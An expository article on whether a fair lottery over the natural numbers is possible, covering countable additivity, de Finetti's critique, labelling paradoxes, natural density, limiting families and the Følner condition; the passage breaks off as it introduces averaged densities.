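# Fair lotteries over the natural numbers: how probability on an infinite set depends on added structure

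## What a fair lottery over the natural numbers asks for, and why standard probability forbids it

A fair lottery over the natural numbers is a draw of one number from 1, 2, 3, … in which every number has the same chance. The standard axioms of probability allow a fair draw from ninety tickets but not from all the natural numbers. This problem bears on actual research. Number theorists talk about the probability that an integer is even, and Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, found that the same conflict with the axioms causes some of the trouble cosmologists have in assigning probabilities across infinitely many universes. The physicist E. T. Jaynes concluded that the notion of such a lottery is mistaken, whereas the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected one of the axioms.

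### The axioms

The standard theory comes from a monograph that Andrei Kolmogorov published in German in 1933 and that was translated into English as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (Kolmogorov, 1950). It begins with a set of possible outcomes, now called the sample space. An event is a set of outcomes. If someone tosses a coin twice, there are four outcomes (HH, HT, TH, TT), and the event "both tosses agree" is the set containing HH and TT. Every event has a probability, which is a real number, and probabilities follow three rules. No probability is negative. The whole sample space has probability 1. If two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

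That last rule is called finite additivity, because repeated use of it covers any finite number of non-overlapping events. Finite sample spaces need no further axiom. For infinite ones, Kolmogorov added another in his second chapter. Its usual modern form is countable additivity, which extends the same rule to an infinite list of non-overlapping events. "Countable" means that the items can be put in a list with a first, a second, a third and so on, without leaving any out.

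A small example illustrates the two rules. If you toss a fair coin until it lands heads, the chance that it takes one toss is 1/2, that it takes two is 1/4, that it takes three is 1/8, and so on.

| | Finite additivity | Countable additivity |
|---|---|---|
| What one may add up | Finitely many non-overlapping events | An infinite list of non-overlapping events |
| In the coin example | At most three tosses: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8 | An odd number of tosses: 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3 |
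| Consequence for any draw from 1, 2, 3, … | The chances of the single numbers sum to 1 or less | The chances of the single numbers sum to exactly 1 |

The bottom row matters most for the lottery. Under finite additivity alone, the chances of any finite set of numbers add up to at most 1, so the sum over all the numbers is also at most 1, but it may be less. Countable additivity requires that sum to equal 1.

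Countable additivity has always had a slightly different standing from the other axioms. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) quotes Maurice Fréchet, who credited Émile Borel with bringing it into probability in 1909. Kolmogorov motivated his first axioms by frequencies in repeated trials, but he wrote that the empirical meaning of this one is "almost impossible to elucidate". *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) illustrates his remark with an event that has probability zero on each trial in an endless series. Countable additivity makes it practically impossible for the event ever to occur, while without the axiom, some probability assignments make the event bound to occur eventually.

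### The proof

Suppose every number has the same chance, p. Either p is positive or it is zero.

If p is positive, the chances of all the tickets sum to infinity rather than 1. However small p is, some finite number of tickets has a combined chance greater than 1. For example, if p is one in a billion, the first two billion tickets have a combined chance of 2.

If p is zero, countable additivity implies that the chance that some number comes up is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0. But some number is certain to come up, so this chance must be 1.

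If probabilities are real numbers, there is no third possibility, because no positive real number is smaller than every fraction 1/n. Wenmackers states this assumption explicitly, and a later approach drops it and uses infinitesimals, which are positive quantities smaller than all those fractions.

Finite additivity is enough to rule out a positive p, but ruling out zero requires countable additivity. Someone who gives up only countable additivity can therefore assign chance zero to every ticket and chance 1 to the whole set, as de Finetti did.

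The second half of the proof rules out p = 0 because the probabilities would sum to 0 rather than 1, not because a ticket with probability zero cannot win. Kolmogorov warned that probability zero does not imply impossibility. On his account, it implies only that the event will practically never happen in a single trial and that its frequency in a long series will be very small.

### Why a draw from an interval escapes

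Standard probability theory allows a uniform draw from the interval [0, 1], even though the interval contains infinitely many points. The probability of landing in a stretch of the interval is the length of that stretch, so each point has probability 0 and the whole interval has probability 1.

The argument against the lottery doesn't apply to a uniform draw from the interval between 0 and 1, because countable additivity allows addition only along a list, and no list contains all the points in the interval. The axiom does imply that any set of points that can be listed, such as all the fractions in the interval, has probability zero, but this is consistent with a total of 1. A stronger rule that allowed addition over every collection of events, listable or not, would rule out the uniform draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) points out that such a rule would leave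 only distributions that put all their probability on a countable set of outcomes.

This escape does not work for the whole real line. The line can be divided into countably many intervals of length 1, all of which would have to be equally likely, so the same proof applies. The obstacle is therefore the division of an event with probability 1 into a countable infinity of equally likely parts.

De Finetti thought it hard to defend a rule that allows a uniform distribution over finitely many cases and over a bounded interval but forbids one over a countably infinite set. According to *Beyond finite additivity*, he reasoned that if the first two are acceptable, the third should be too. This argument from analogy does not show that countable additivity is false, but it does put the burden of justification on anyone who wants to treat the countable case differently.

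### What the standard theory leaves

Every countably additive lottery over the natural numbers favours early numbers, in the sense that the numbers from 1 to some finite N hold at least 99% of the probability. The chances of the individual numbers sum to 1, so the running total for 1 to N approaches 1 as N grows and reaches 0.99 at some finite N. If the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, N is 7, since the first seven numbers hold 127/128 of the probability. If the first billion numbers have equal chances and the rest have none, N is 990 million. Other distributions can make N as large as one likes, but it is always finite, and the infinitely many numbers beyond it share at most 1% of the probability.

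De Finetti objected that countable additivity, a supposedly neutral formal rule, compels us "to assign practically the entire probability to some finite set of events" (quoted in Bartha 2004, *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*). Even someone who knows nothing about how the number will be drawn must concentrate their probability on some finite stretch of the numbers. The philosopher Kevin Kelly made the same objection about scientific hypotheses. If a general law might have a counterexample someday, countable additivity makes the counterexample far more likely to appear within some finite stretch of the future than in all the time after that.

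One reply is that the bias is realistic. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach doubted that anything could count as selecting an integer at random, because any actual process would favour numbers early in the sequence. Bartha answers that this concerns physical chance, and that a person's degrees of belief need not copy it. If two coins look alike, but one lands heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time, someone who picks one blindly should have a degree of belief of 1/2 in heads, even though neither coin is fair. Likewise, for every mechanism that favours ticket m over ticket n there is another with the two exchanged, and someone who has no idea which mechanism is in use may treat the tickets alike. Bartha concedes that the same dispute then arises over how to weigh the mechanisms, but physical bias alone does not settle what the degrees of belief should be.

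### From de Finetti to God's lottery

Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, dates de Finetti's change of mind to the second half of 1929. De Finetti's first paper on the subject appeared in 1930, and Fréchet answered it in an open letter, the first of four in a published exchange. Fréchet agreed that countable additivity does not follow from finite additivity. He proposed to require it by definition anyway and to accept that some events have no probability, just as measure theory had accepted that some sets have no length. De Finetti replied that probability already has a meaning, so its properties must be proved and cannot be set by convention. He also found it bizarre that the axiom rules out any infinite list of exclusive events, one of which must happen, whose probabilities are all of the same order of magnitude.

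Fréchet then tried to give a proof based on frequencies. In any finite run of trials, the frequencies of all the outcomes add up to 1, so if frequencies approximate probabilities, he argued, the probabilities should add up to 1 too. De Finetti's counterexample is close to the lottery itself. It uses repeated fair draws, where it is practically certain that n draws produce n different numbers. Each of those numbers has frequency 1/n, so the frequencies sum to 1 at every stage, while the frequency of any given number shrinks towards zero. The limit of the sums is therefore 1 but the sum of the limits is 0, and Fréchet's argument needed the two to be equal.

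According to Norton, in *The Infinite Lottery*, de Finetti wrote of an integer "chosen at random" rather than of tickets, and later writers attached his name to the lottery. In 1989 the philosophers Storrs McCall and D. M. Armstrong published a version called "God's lottery", in which God picks a positive integer fairly and whoever holds the winning ticket receives eternal salvation. Participants have to choose between sets of tickets: numbers 1 to 100 or 101 to 1,000,000; all the even numbers or all the multiples of three; the multiples of six or the multiples of three.

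If every ticket has probability zero, finite additivity gives both sets in the first choice a total probability of zero, so there seems to be no reason to prefer either, even though one has 100 tickets and the other has 999,900. In the last choice, the multiples of three seem better than the multiples of six because they include all the multiples of six and other numbers too. But Georg Cantor's way of comparing infinite sets treats two sets as the same size if their members can be paired off. We can pair 3 with 6, 6 with 12, 9 with 18 and so on, so by his standard the two sets are equally large.

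Making all tickets equally probable settles some comparisons between sets of tickets but not others. Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, used the comparisons "more probable" and "equally probable" instead of numbers. He assumed that removing the same tickets from both sides never changes a comparison, and that anything possible is more probable than something impossible. Given these assumptions, 101 to 1,000,000 is more probable than 1 to 100. The multiples of three are also more probable than the multiples of six, because removing the shared tickets leaves some on one side and none on the other. When the even numbers are compared with the multiples of three, however, removing the shared multiples of six leaves infinitely many tickets on each side. Vallentyne shows that in cases of this kind, the equal probability of all tickets does not determine which set is more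 probable.

### Four wishes

Wenmackers and Horsten (2010), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, set out what people take for granted about ordinary lotteries as four principles. In a lottery with 90 tickets, the example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* uses, they come to this:

- **FAIR**: every ticket has the same probability, 1/90.
- **ALL**: every combination of tickets has a probability; for a combination of k tickets it is k/90.
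- **SUM**: the probability of a combination is the sum of the probabilities of its tickets.
- **LABEL**: it makes no difference which ticket carries which number. Rearranging the labels leaves the probability of every event as it was.

A lottery with finitely many tickets can satisfy all four conditions at once. With infinitely many tickets, the proof above shows that FAIR and SUM exclude each other if SUM means countable additivity and probabilities are real numbers. Chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy ALL and SUM, but the lottery is then not fair. Wenmackers and Horsten reasonably treat FAIR as non-negotiable, since a lottery that violates it is not a fair lottery, and so they look for another reading of SUM.

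Giving up ALL is not enough by itself to avoid the contradiction. The proof uses only the probabilities of the single tickets and of the set of all tickets, so it still works if other sets have none. Natural density, the number theorists' measure that gives the even numbers 1/2, leaves many sets without a value and still violates countable additivity. Keeping countable additivity by restricting the events requires denying probabilities to the single tickets. Bartha defends a version of this view, on which one can be equally confident in ticket 5 and ticket 500 without having a numerical degree of belief in either.

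### Equal tickets and interchangeable labels

LABEL also leads to a contradiction, even without countable additivity. Norton's version divides the numbers into three sets: 1, 4, 7, …; 2, 5, 8, …; and 3, 6, 9, …. The labels of any two of these sets can be exchanged, member for member, so by LABEL all three have the same chance. If chances add up, each has a chance of 1/3. But the first two sets can also be combined and their labels exchanged with those of the third: 1 with 3, 2 with 6, 4 with 9, 5 with 12, and so on. No label is left over, since both collections are infinite. By LABEL, the multiples of three are then as likely as all the other numbers together, which gives them a chance of 1/2.

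Wenmackers and Horsten argue for the same conclusion by claiming that LABEL gives the even numbers, the odd numbers and the set of all numbers the same probability. Norton's example is more rigorous, because rearranging all the labels can turn the even numbers into the odd ones but never into the whole set.

"Fair" can therefore mean either that any two tickets have the same chance (FAIR) or that no reshuffling of the labels changes the chance of any event (LABEL). LABEL implies FAIR, since exchanging two labels is a reshuffling. In a finite lottery FAIR also implies LABEL, because an event's probability depends only on how many tickets it contains, and reshuffling doesn't change that number. In an infinite lottery, FAIR and finite additivity guarantee that probabilities stay the same only under reshufflings that move finitely many labels. Such a reshuffling removes finitely many tickets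 from an event and adds equally many, each with the same chance.

Philosophers disagree about which sense is right. Wenmackers and Horsten are somewhat uncomfortable abandoning LABEL, but prefer that to abandoning the laws of probability. Norton instead keeps LABEL and drops even finite additivity. Pruss (2022) also holds that the order of the ticket numbers is irrelevant in a truly fair lottery, and has grown sympathetic to a proposal by Peter van Inwagen that avoids the contradiction by assigning probabilities to only some sets of tickets. Every finite set has probability zero, every set that leaves out only finitely many tickets has probability one, and no other set has a probability. The drawback is that the proposal gives no probability that an even number will come up.

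Most people want the even numbers to have probability 1/2 and the multiples of three to have probability 1/3. Sorting the numbers by their remainder on division by three gives three sets, and reshufflings that exchange these sets support the 1/3. But another reshuffling exchanges the multiples of three with all the other numbers, which would give the multiples of three probability 1/2. Keeping the familiar answers therefore requires accepting some infinite reshufflings and rejecting others, and the equality of the single tickets gives no reason to prefer either kind. The usual reason comes from the order of the numbers, since about one in three is a multiple of three in any long run of consecutive integers.

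## Defining probability as a limit over growing finite sets

Any long run of consecutive integers contains about as many even numbers as odd ones. Mathematicians use this to define the probability of drawing an even number as the limit of the share of even numbers in larger and larger finite sets. The limit depends on which finite sets they use, because giving every number an equal chance does not by itself determine the probability.

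### What equal chances settle

If all tickets have the same chance, how likely one finite set of tickets is to contain the winner, relative to another, depends only on their sizes. A set of 200 tickets is twice as likely to contain the winner as a set of 100. Counting measure assigns each finite set its number of members and each infinite set the value infinity. It is countably additive, but its total over all the tickets is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution.

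According to Taraldsen (2019), in *Conditional probability in Rényi spaces*, Alfréd Rényi proposed new axioms in 1955 because he wanted probability theory to include measures with an infinite total. He started from conditional probability, which Kolmogorov had defined in terms of the probabilities of events. Given a measure μ, the probability of A given B is μ(A ∩ B) / μ(B), where A ∩ B is the set of outcomes that A and B share. This formula applies whenever μ(B) is positive and finite, even if the total measure is infinite.

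In the lottery, B can therefore be any finite set with at least one ticket, and the formula gives the share of B's tickets that lie in A. If someone learns that the winning number has at most two digits, the probability that it is even is 49/99.

Rényi also required these conditional probabilities to be consistent with one another. If B is part of a larger set C, the probability of A given B must equal the probability of A ∩ B given C, divided by the probability of B given C. For example, the first four tickets make up 4/10 of the first ten, and the even tickets among those four make up 2/10, so the probability of an even number given the first four tickets must be 1/2. *Conditional probability and improper priors* (Taraldsen and Lindqvist, 2016) shows that any family of conditional probabilities that obeys Rényi's axioms comes from a single measure, which is unique up to a constant factor.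 When the tickets are equally likely, that measure is counting measure. Giving each ticket a weight of 5 instead of 1 would not change any of the conditional probabilities.

Statisticians call a starting distribution with an infinite total an improper prior. Taraldsen and Lindqvist often hear the objection that improper priors need no separate theory because they are just limits of ordinary distributions. They answer that real numbers are also limits of fractions, yet most people treat them as numbers in their own right. Similarly, *Statistics with improper posteriors* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2018) identifies the uniform law on the real line with a collection of ordinary distributions, not only with the limit of that collection.

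However, Rényi's approach does not assign a probability to the even numbers. For it to do so, B would have to be the set of all tickets, and the formula would then divide infinity by infinity. The formula also divides infinity by infinity if someone learns that the winning number is even and asks whether it is a multiple of four. Smeenk (2013), in *Predictability Crisis in Early Universe Cosmology*, uses the even numbers to argue that the number of elements in each set is not enough to fix the probability.

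Any probability worked out from the sizes of sets alone must be the same for the even numbers and the multiples of four. Both sets are infinite and both leave out infinitely many numbers, so some relabelling of the tickets turns the first into the second, and relabelling does not change the size of any set.

### Adding a limiting family

A limiting family supplies what is missing. It is a sequence of finite sets F₁, F₂, F₃, … in which each set contains the one before and every natural number eventually appears. Write |S| for the number of members of a finite set S. The probability of a set A relative to the family is then

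P(A) = the limit of |A ∩ Fₙ| / |Fₙ| as n grows,

provided that this limit exists. The fraction is the probability that A contains the winner in an ordinary fair lottery with the tickets in Fₙ. The limit is p if, for any margin of error, the fraction eventually comes within that margin of p and stays there.

Some results hold for every limiting family. A single ticket has probability 1/|Fₙ| once Fₙ contains it, and this tends to 0. Any finite set of tickets therefore gets probability 0, and any set that leaves out only finitely many tickets gets probability 1. If two non-overlapping sets both have limits, the limit for their union is the sum of their limits, so finite additivity holds. Countable additivity fails, as it does for any fair lottery over the natural numbers whose probabilities are real numbers.

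The families give different probabilities to sets such as the even numbers, which contain infinitely many tickets and leave out infinitely many. However, they all approach the same measure once the probabilities are rescaled. In the lottery on Fₙ, each ticket has probability 1/|Fₙ|, so multiplying by |Fₙ| gives each ticket in Fₙ a weight of 1. As n grows, these weights approach counting measure. *Approximation of improper priors* (Bioche and Druilhet, 2013) defines convergence up to a constant factor in this way, and one of its proofs implies that every limiting family leads to the same counting measure. Assigning a probability to the even numbers therefore requires knowing the family as well as the measure it approaches.

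### Natural density

The usual choice is Fₙ = {1, 2, …, n}, and the resulting limit is natural density, the measure that number theorists use.

The first n numbers include n/2 even numbers if n is even and (n − 1)/2 if n is odd. The share of even numbers is therefore either 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2n), and its limit as n grows is 1/2. Likewise, for any positive whole number k, the number of multiples of k up to n is n/k rounded down, so their share is within 1/n of 1/k, and their density is 1/k. Each other remainder class, such as the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by k, also has density 1/k.

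At most √n of the numbers from 1 to n are squares, so their share of these numbers is at most 1/√n, which tends to 0. The set of squares therefore has probability 0, even though it is infinite.

The primes thin out much more slowly. Apart from 2, 3 and 5, no prime is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Only 8 of every 30 consecutive numbers are divisible by none of these, so the long-run share of primes is at most 8/30. Excluding the multiples of 7 as well lowers this bound to 8/35, and continuing through the larger primes brings it as close to 0 as one likes, so the primes also have density 0.

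| Set | Members up to 100 | Members up to 1,000,000 | Natural density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 500,000 | 1/2 |
| Multiples of 7 | 14 | 142,857 | 1/7 |
| Squares | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Primes | 25 | 78,498 | 0 |

Some sets have no natural density because the share never converges. Wenmackers says that natural density depends on choosing both an order for the tickets and a sequence of places at which to cut that order off. She grants that the usual order and cutoffs may be the best motivated because they are so natural and simple, but they are still a choice.

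### Other orders, other answers

One can build a limiting family by listing the tickets in some order and letting Fₙ be the first n tickets. The probability of a set is then its long-run frequency in the list. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability*, study such frequencies for infinite sequences in general. Rearranging infinitely many entries can change a long-run frequency, but rearranging finitely many cannot, because beyond some point both lists have the same entries in the same places.

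Suppose we list two odd numbers, then one even number, and keep going like this:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

Every natural number appears exactly once, so the tickets are the same as before. But only one entry in three is even, so the even numbers now have probability 1/3. This list goes through the odd numbers twice as fast as the even ones, so its first 300 entries contain the odd numbers up to 399 but the even numbers only up to 200.

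A similar list can give the even numbers any probability. For a target strictly between 0 and 1, the next entry is the next even number whenever the share of even numbers so far is below the target, and the next odd number otherwise. Later entries change the share less and less, so it converges to the target. For a target of 0, the even numbers go only in positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the odd numbers fill the rest. For a target of 1, the odd and even numbers swap places.

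The same recipe works for sets other than the even numbers. Brech, Brendle and Telles (2024) state the general result in *Density cardinals*. If a set of natural numbers is infinite and leaves out infinitely many numbers, then for each density from 0 to 1, some reordering gives the set that density, and another leaves it with no density.

A limiting family can also add many tickets at a time. Let Fₙ contain the numbers from 1 to n together with the first n² squares. The family is nested and covers every number, but squares make up almost all of Fₙ when n is large. F₁₀ has 107 members, of which 100 are squares, and F₁₀₀ has 10,090, of which 10,000 are squares. The squares therefore have probability 1 relative to this family, although their natural density is 0.

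### Bartha's relabelling

Bartha presents the same dependence as a paradox about labels, using an example he credits to Norton. Divide the tickets into four classes by their remainder on division by four:

- ONE: 1, 5, 9, …
- TWO: 2, 6, 10, …
- THREE: 3, 7, 11, …
- FOUR: 4, 8, 12, …

Each class contains every fourth ticket, so it seems each should have probability 1/4. But we can list the same tickets in a new order, with the members of ONE in the odd positions, the members of THREE in positions 2, 6, 10, …, and all the even tickets in positions 4, 8, 12, …. The new list begins 1, 3, 5, 2, 9, 7, 13, 4, 17, 11. If we relabel each ticket with its position on the new list, the tickets in ONE are exactly those with odd labels. The reasoning that gave odd-labelled tickets probability 1/2 on the old list now gives ONE probability 1/2.

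| Class | Probability by the old list | Probability by the new list |
|---|---|---|
| ONE | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| TWO | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| THREE | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| FOUR | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Each column on its own is a consistent assignment of probabilities to the four classes, with values that add up to 1. A contradiction arises only under LABEL, the principle that relabelling never changes a probability, because LABEL requires both columns to hold at once.

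Bartha therefore rejects LABEL and proposes a test for which relabellings should preserve probabilities. Suppose some relabellings turn a set into several non-overlapping copies of itself. If these relabellings preserve probability, each copy is as probable as the original, so two copies must not fit inside one original. More generally, a larger number of copies must not fit inside a smaller number.

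Arbitrary relabellings fail the test. One relabelling turns the odd numbers into ONE and another turns them into THREE, so all three sets would have to be equally probable. But ONE and THREE together make up the odd numbers, so the odd numbers would also have to be twice as probable as themselves. Bartha shows that permitting only shifts by a fixed number, rearrangements of finitely many tickets, and combinations of the two avoids this contradiction.

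He adds that a uniform draw from the interval between 0 and 1 is also sensitive to relabelling. If we squeeze the lower half of the interval into the lowest quarter and stretch the upper half over the rest, every point gets exactly one new label, but the half that had probability 1/2 now has length 1/4. Nobody takes this to refute the uniform distribution, because that distribution depends on the distances between points, and the relabelling changes them. Bartha thinks that a fair lottery over the natural numbers likewise depends on how the tickets are arranged.

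Norton (2021), in *Infinite Lottery Machines*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. Each list favours some tickets by the standard of the other, so adopting either adds a restriction that the original lottery did not have. Bartha and Norton agree on the numbers but disagree about whether the arrangement of the tickets is part of the lottery.

### Rearranged series and Jaynes's rule

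Some infinite sums depend on order in the same way. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. If we put its terms in the order used above for the tickets, we get

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …,

which has exactly the same terms but adds up to about 1.040. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent: it has a finite sum, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms alone to minus infinity. In the nineteenth century, Bernhard Riemann proved that the terms of any conditionally convergent series can be rearranged to give any sum at all. His method resembles the recipe for the even numbers. Add positive terms while the total is below the target and negative terms while it is above. Neither supply ever runs out, just as a list of tickets never runs out of even or odd numbers.

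By contrast, a sum of positive terms, such as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, is the same in any order. Under countable additivity, the probability of a set of tickets is a sum of this kind, so the order of the tickets cannot affect it. Order matters in the fair lottery because each ticket has probability 0, and adding zeros cannot give the even numbers a probability of 1/2.

In *The Rearrangement Number*, Blass, Brendle and colleagues (2016) proved that for any countable list of reorderings, some conditionally convergent series keeps the same sum under all of them. Brech and colleagues proved a similar result for densities. Given any countable list of reorderings, they construct an infinite set with density 0 in every one by choosing numbers that lie further and further apart in each order. Computer programs can be put in a list, so some infinite set of tickets has probability 0 under every ordering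 that a program could generate.

Jaynes himself compared the lottery with conditionally convergent series. In a passage that Norton reprints, he remarked that a suitable limiting process can give the even numbers any probability between 0 and 1. He blamed the paradoxes on people starting with an infinite set without specifying any limiting process, then asking questions whose answers depend on how the limit was approached. He held that an infinite set has no properties in probability theory until someone has specified the process that generates it from finite sets, and that taking the limit should always be the last step of a calculation.

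Under Jaynes's rule, "the probability that an integer is even is 1/2" means that in a fair lottery on the numbers from 1 to n, the probability of drawing an even number approaches 1/2 as n grows. If the lotteries instead use the first n terms of the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, the probability approaches 1/3. Both claims are true, and they appear to conflict only if one leaves out the limiting process.

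Norton objects that Jaynes gives no good reason to reject infinite sets that come without a preferred order, and that cosmologists have to reason about such sets. Wenmackers agrees with Jaynes that using probability on an infinite sample space requires an explicit choice of limiting process. But she points out that this choice does not fully remove the original paradox, since natural density still violates countable additivity. The rule therefore explains why people get different answers for the even numbers, but it does not make the fair lottery fit Kolmogorov's theory.

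### When different families agree

Many limiting families do agree about the even numbers. Adding one to each member of {1, …, n} gives {2, …, n + 1}, which has only one new member. A limiting family of finite sets Fₙ satisfies the Følner condition if the number of new members this shift produces, divided by |Fₙ|, tends to 0 as n grows.

Each Fₙ consists of runs of consecutive numbers. For example, {1, 2, 3, 7, 8} has two runs, 1 to 3 and 7 to 8. Shifting the set by one adds one new member at the end of each run, in this case 4 and 9. The number of new members therefore equals the number of runs, so the Følner condition requires the average run length to grow without limit.

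The even numbers therefore always get probability 1/2. Even and odd numbers alternate within a run, so their counts differ by at most one. If Fₙ has r runs, its even and odd counts differ by at most r, so the share of even numbers is within r / (2|Fₙ|) of 1/2. This margin tends to 0 under the Følner condition.

The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, … fails the condition. Its first 300 entries are the numbers from 1 to 201 and the 99 odd numbers from 203 to 399. These form 100 separate runs of consecutive numbers, so shifting the set by one replaces a third of it, and the fraction stays at a third as the list goes on.

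The other results for natural density also carry over. The number of multiples of k in a run of L consecutive numbers differs from L/k by less than one, so every family that satisfies the condition gives them probability 1/k. Such a run contains at most √L + 1 squares, which is a negligible share when L is large, so the squares get probability 0. The argument about primes used only remainder classes, so the primes also get probability 0.

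A family can break the Følner condition and still give the even numbers probability 1/2. The family whose sets consist almost entirely of squares does this, because squares alternate between odd and even. However, no square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so this family gives the numbers 2, 5, 8, … probability 0 instead of 1/3.

The Følner condition does not determine the probability of every set that has a natural density. One example is the set made up of the blocks {11}, {101, 102}, {1001, 1002, 1003} and so on, where the k-th block contains the k numbers that follow 10ᵏ. The blocks are so far apart that the set has natural density 0. Let Fₙ contain the numbers from 1 to n and the first n² blocks. F₁₀ has 5,060 members, of which 5,050 come from the blocks, and the blocks' share of Fₙ approaches 1 as n grows. Their average length also grows without limit, so the family satisfies the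 Følner condition, but it gives the set probability 1.

Families that satisfy the Følner condition can disagree about a set that is rare overall but contains runs of every length. They all agree on a set exactly when its share of a window of D consecutive numbers approaches a single value as D grows, at the same rate wherever the window lies. The even numbers have this property because the counts of even and odd numbers in any window differ by at most one. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, use the property as a step in constructing a different kind of average.

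Limiting families that satisfy the Følner condition have the kind of symmetry that Bartha attributed to the lottery itself. If shifting a set by one leaves its probability unchanged, the odd numbers and the even numbers are equally probable, so each set has probability 1/2. This symmetry comes from treating the tickets as a row in which neighbouring numbers stay neighbours.

### Where the boundary never becomes negligible

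The same reasoning applies to points in space, where the finite sets are usually regions that grow outwards from a centre. On a flat plane, a disc of radius r has area πr², so increasing the radius from 1,000 to 1,001 adds only 0.2% to the area, and this percentage tends to 0 as the disc grows. Moving the centre of a large disc by one unit therefore barely changes the share of the disc that a set occupies, because the new disc lies within a slightly larger disc around the old centre. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that the long-run share of a set does not depend on the centre in any space where all balls of the same radius have the same size and the percentage added by a fixed increase in radius tends to 0 as the balls grow.

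The result can fail on an infinite network in which every point has exactly three neighbours and no path loops back. Removing the link between two neighbouring points, x and y, splits the network into two halves. Let A be the half that contains y, and let each region consist of all points within r steps of a centre in the original network.

If the centre is x, the region consists of x and three branches of equal size, one of which lies in A, so the share of A tends to 1/3. If the centre is y, A contains y and two of the three branches, so its share tends to 2/3. With r = 10, the region has 3,070 points, of which A contains 1,023 if the centre is x and 2,047 if it is y. Moving the centre one step from x to y therefore doubles the limiting probability of A.

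The proof for the plane fails here because about half the points of each region lie in its outermost layer. No family of finite regions can make the boundary negligible, because every finite region has more links leading out of it than it has points. A connected region with k points has k − 1 internal links. Each point has three links, and each internal link uses two of the 3k link-ends, so 3k − 2(k − 1) = k + 2 links lead out. A region with k points in several pieces has even more links leading out.

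Hyperbolic space, in which the circumference of a circle grows exponentially with its radius, has the same property. In a hyperbolic plane with the standard unit of length, about 63% of the area of a very large disc lies within one unit of its edge. Moving the centre by one unit can replace a fixed share of the disc, however large it is, so the limiting share of a set can depend on where the disc is centred. Changing the shape of the regions does not help either, because the perimeter of any finite region is greater than its area in these units.

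## Sets with no natural density, and other ways of averaging

Natural density gives no probability to some ordinary sets. The standard example is the set of numbers whose first digit is 1 (1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199 and so on). As n grows, the share of these numbers among 1 to n keeps rising and falling without approaching a limit. Some other averages give this set the probability log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, while others also leave it without a value.

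### A share that never settles

The share of numbers that begin with 1 is exactly 1/9 just before each power of ten, since it is 1 out of 9, 11 out of 99 and 111 out of 999. Every number then begins with 1 until the first digit changes to 2, which raises the share to 11/19, 111/199 or 1,111/1,999. These fractions approach 5/9. No further number begins with 1 until the next power of ten, so the share falls back to 1/9.

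Janvresse and de la Rue give a formula for the whole cycle in *From Uniform Distributions to Benford's Law*. Write n as a × 10ᵏ, with 1 ≤ a < 10. For large k, the share of whole numbers from 1 to n whose first digit is 1 is close to 1 − 8/(9a) if a is less than 2, and to 10/(9a) if a is 2 or more.

The upper density of a set is the highest value that its share of the first n numbers keeps coming arbitrarily close to as n grows, and the lower density is the lowest. Every set has both, and it has a natural density exactly when they are equal. Jech points out in *The Logarithmic Distribution of Leading Digits and Finitely Additive Measures* that the numbers beginning with 1 have an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9.

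A limiting family can produce either value because it can skip most of the cutoffs. The sets {1, …, 10ᵏ} give these numbers probability 1/9, the sets {1, …, 2 × 10ᵏ} give them 5/9, and the sets {1, …, 4 × 10ᵏ} give them 5/18. All three families keep the tickets in their usual order and satisfy the Følner condition, so these two requirements together do not determine the probability.

### Two events with a density whose overlap has none

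The sets that do have a natural density cause a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the numbers n for which n plus the number of digits in n is even. These are the odd numbers from 1 to 9, the even numbers from 10 to 99, the odd numbers from 100 to 999, and so on. The set contains every second number in each stretch, so its density is 1/2. The odd numbers also have density 1/2.

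The numbers in both sets are the odd numbers with an odd number of digits. There are 455 of them up to 999, or 45.5%, and still only 455 up to 9,999, or 4.6%. Their share keeps swinging between values near 5/11 and 1/22, so the overlap has no density.

Kolmogorov's theory requires the events to form an algebra, meaning that if A and B are events, then so are "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". The sets with a natural density do not form an algebra, so natural density is not a probability function in the usual sense. It assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two events above, but no probability to both happening, to at least one happening, or to one given the other.

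Kerkvliet and Meester show that adding the missing overlaps brings in every set of natural numbers, so it does not help. Take any set A. Build a set X by choosing one number from each of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on, taking the odd number if it belongs to A and the even number otherwise. X contains exactly one number from each pair, so its density is 1/2, and its odd numbers are exactly those in A. A set Y built the same way, with odd and even exchanged, also has density 1/2, and its even numbers are exactly those in A. The odd numbers in X and the even numbers in Y together make up A. Any algebra that contains all the sets with a density therefore contains A too, even if A has no density.

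Kerkvliet and Meester conclude that requiring the events to form an algebra is too strong. They require only that the complement of an event and the union of two disjoint events are also events. Finite additivity can still be stated under these conditions, but it no longer rules out a collection of bets that is certain to lose, as it would on an algebra. They therefore check separately that the probabilities they construct allow no such collection.

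### Averaging the average

If a share keeps swinging, one can average it over all the cutoffs so far. Let R₁(n) be the share of a set among the numbers 1 to n, and define

R₂(n) = (R₁(1) + R₁(2) + … + R₁(n)) / n.

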